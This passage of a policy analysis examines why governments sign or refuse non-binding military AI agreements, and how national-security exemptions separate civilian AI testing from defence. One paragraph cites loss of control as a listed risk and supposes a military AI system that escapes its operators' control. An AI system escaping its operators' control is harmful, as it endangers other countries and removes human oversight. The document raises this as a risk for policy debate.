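Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, gave the clearest official explanation. He told Reuters in A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves when their adversaries may not do the same. Both sides would be safer if both held back, but each has reason to go ahead if it expects the other to cheat. Like the worry about relative gains, this fear is strongest between rivals. Brekelmans said Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it urgent both to develop AI and to work on using it responsibly.

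His own government signed, so the dilemma does not always lead to refusal. A voluntary text should hardly create a dilemma, since a government can sign it and ignore it. The dilemma would matter more to officials who expect their own lawyers, parliament or allies to hold them to the promise. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document.

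Israel took part in the 2023 summit but did not sign, and Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, gives a similar reason. It reports that Israel feared the commitment would put it at a disadvantage against its enemies. The article quotes no official, so this is the site's account rather than a stated government position. It is plausible, because several of Israel's enemies are armed groups that would not sign such a text.

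Battlefield need is less convincing as a general explanation for why governments don't sign. Ukraine needs military AI as urgently as any country and was using facial recognition and AI-assisted aiming systems against Russia by early 2023, yet it endorsed both the Seoul and A Coruña texts. A government at war may even gain from signing if the signature reassures the allies that supply its weapons.

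Several attendees and delegates in A Coruña told Reuters that some countries were reluctant to sign joint agreements because of tension between the United States and its European allies, a reason that had little to do with AI. RSIS mentions the fear at the time that the United States might annex Greenland. A government that relied on American troops might have decided that this was a bad time to sign a security text without the United States.

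*Pathways to Action* clearly protects states' option to hide what their weapons can do, though officials rarely admit that they want to. It asks states to share their policies and methods for assessing risk only "where consistent with national security", and it sets the same condition on visits between military research centres. It does not ask them to share test results.

Rivals can still agree on limits when they see a common danger, as Trump and Xi apparently did in November 2026. Bessent said they agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, but that they ruled out autonomous AI only for "major" military actions, AsiaOne reported. That could leave room for a drone that chooses its own targets in a smaller operation, depending on what counts as involvement. In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was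 the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

### How exemptions separate the two subjects

A national-security exemption keeps military or intelligence work outside the scope of an agreement or law. The Council of Europe's convention on AI contains exemptions for defence and national security. The EU's AI Act leaves out systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Network doesn't need such an exemption because its members have no duty to share anything.

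Military exemptions let a government take part in civilian work without opening its military systems to foreigners. If a country's army adapts a commercial model to analyse drone footage, for example, the country's AI safety institute can test the commercial version with foreign partners and publish the results, while the army tests its own version in secret. The partners learn how the original model behaves, but not what the army has added or how well the army's version works.

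Israel's choices suggest that whether an agreement covers defence can matter more to a government than whether it is legally binding. Israel signed the Council of Europe's convention, a treaty that does not cover defence, but not the call to action from The Hague, which has no legal force and was entirely about defence. If Israel had mainly wanted to avoid legal obligations, it would more likely have done the reverse. The two decisions were 19 months apart, though, so other things may have changed in between.

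One objection to exempting military AI is that it leaves out some of the most dangerous uses of the technology. A faulty targeting system can kill people within seconds, and two such systems facing each other could escalate a crisis before anyone understood what was happening. The signatories in A Coruña listed miscalculation, escalation and loss of control among the risks. A military system that escaped its operators' control would endanger other countries whether or not it was secret.

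Civilian and military AI are also hard to separate. In a call to action (Government of the Netherlands, 2023), governments recognised that AI develops mainly in the civilian domain. Armed forces can therefore start from the same models that the institutes test. But once an army retrains a model or removes its safeguards, the institutes' test results may no longer apply. Officials who cite those results as evidence that the military version is safe may give false reassurance.

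There is still a good practical argument for exemptions. Without them, many governments would probably refuse to join civilian agreements, and oversight of weapons would not improve. Armed forces also have good reason to keep some test results secret, because an enemy who knew when a targeting system fails could exploit the weakness. An army exempt from one agreement is still bound by the law of war and its own government's rules.

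This argument justifies keeping some results from foreign governments, but not leaving military systems without independent checks. Domestic inspectors with security clearance could examine these systems, and governments could tell one another how they test without revealing what they found. *Pathways to Action* encourages this kind of exchange. However, each government decides what it can safely share, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether an army has kept its test results secret or never ran the tests.
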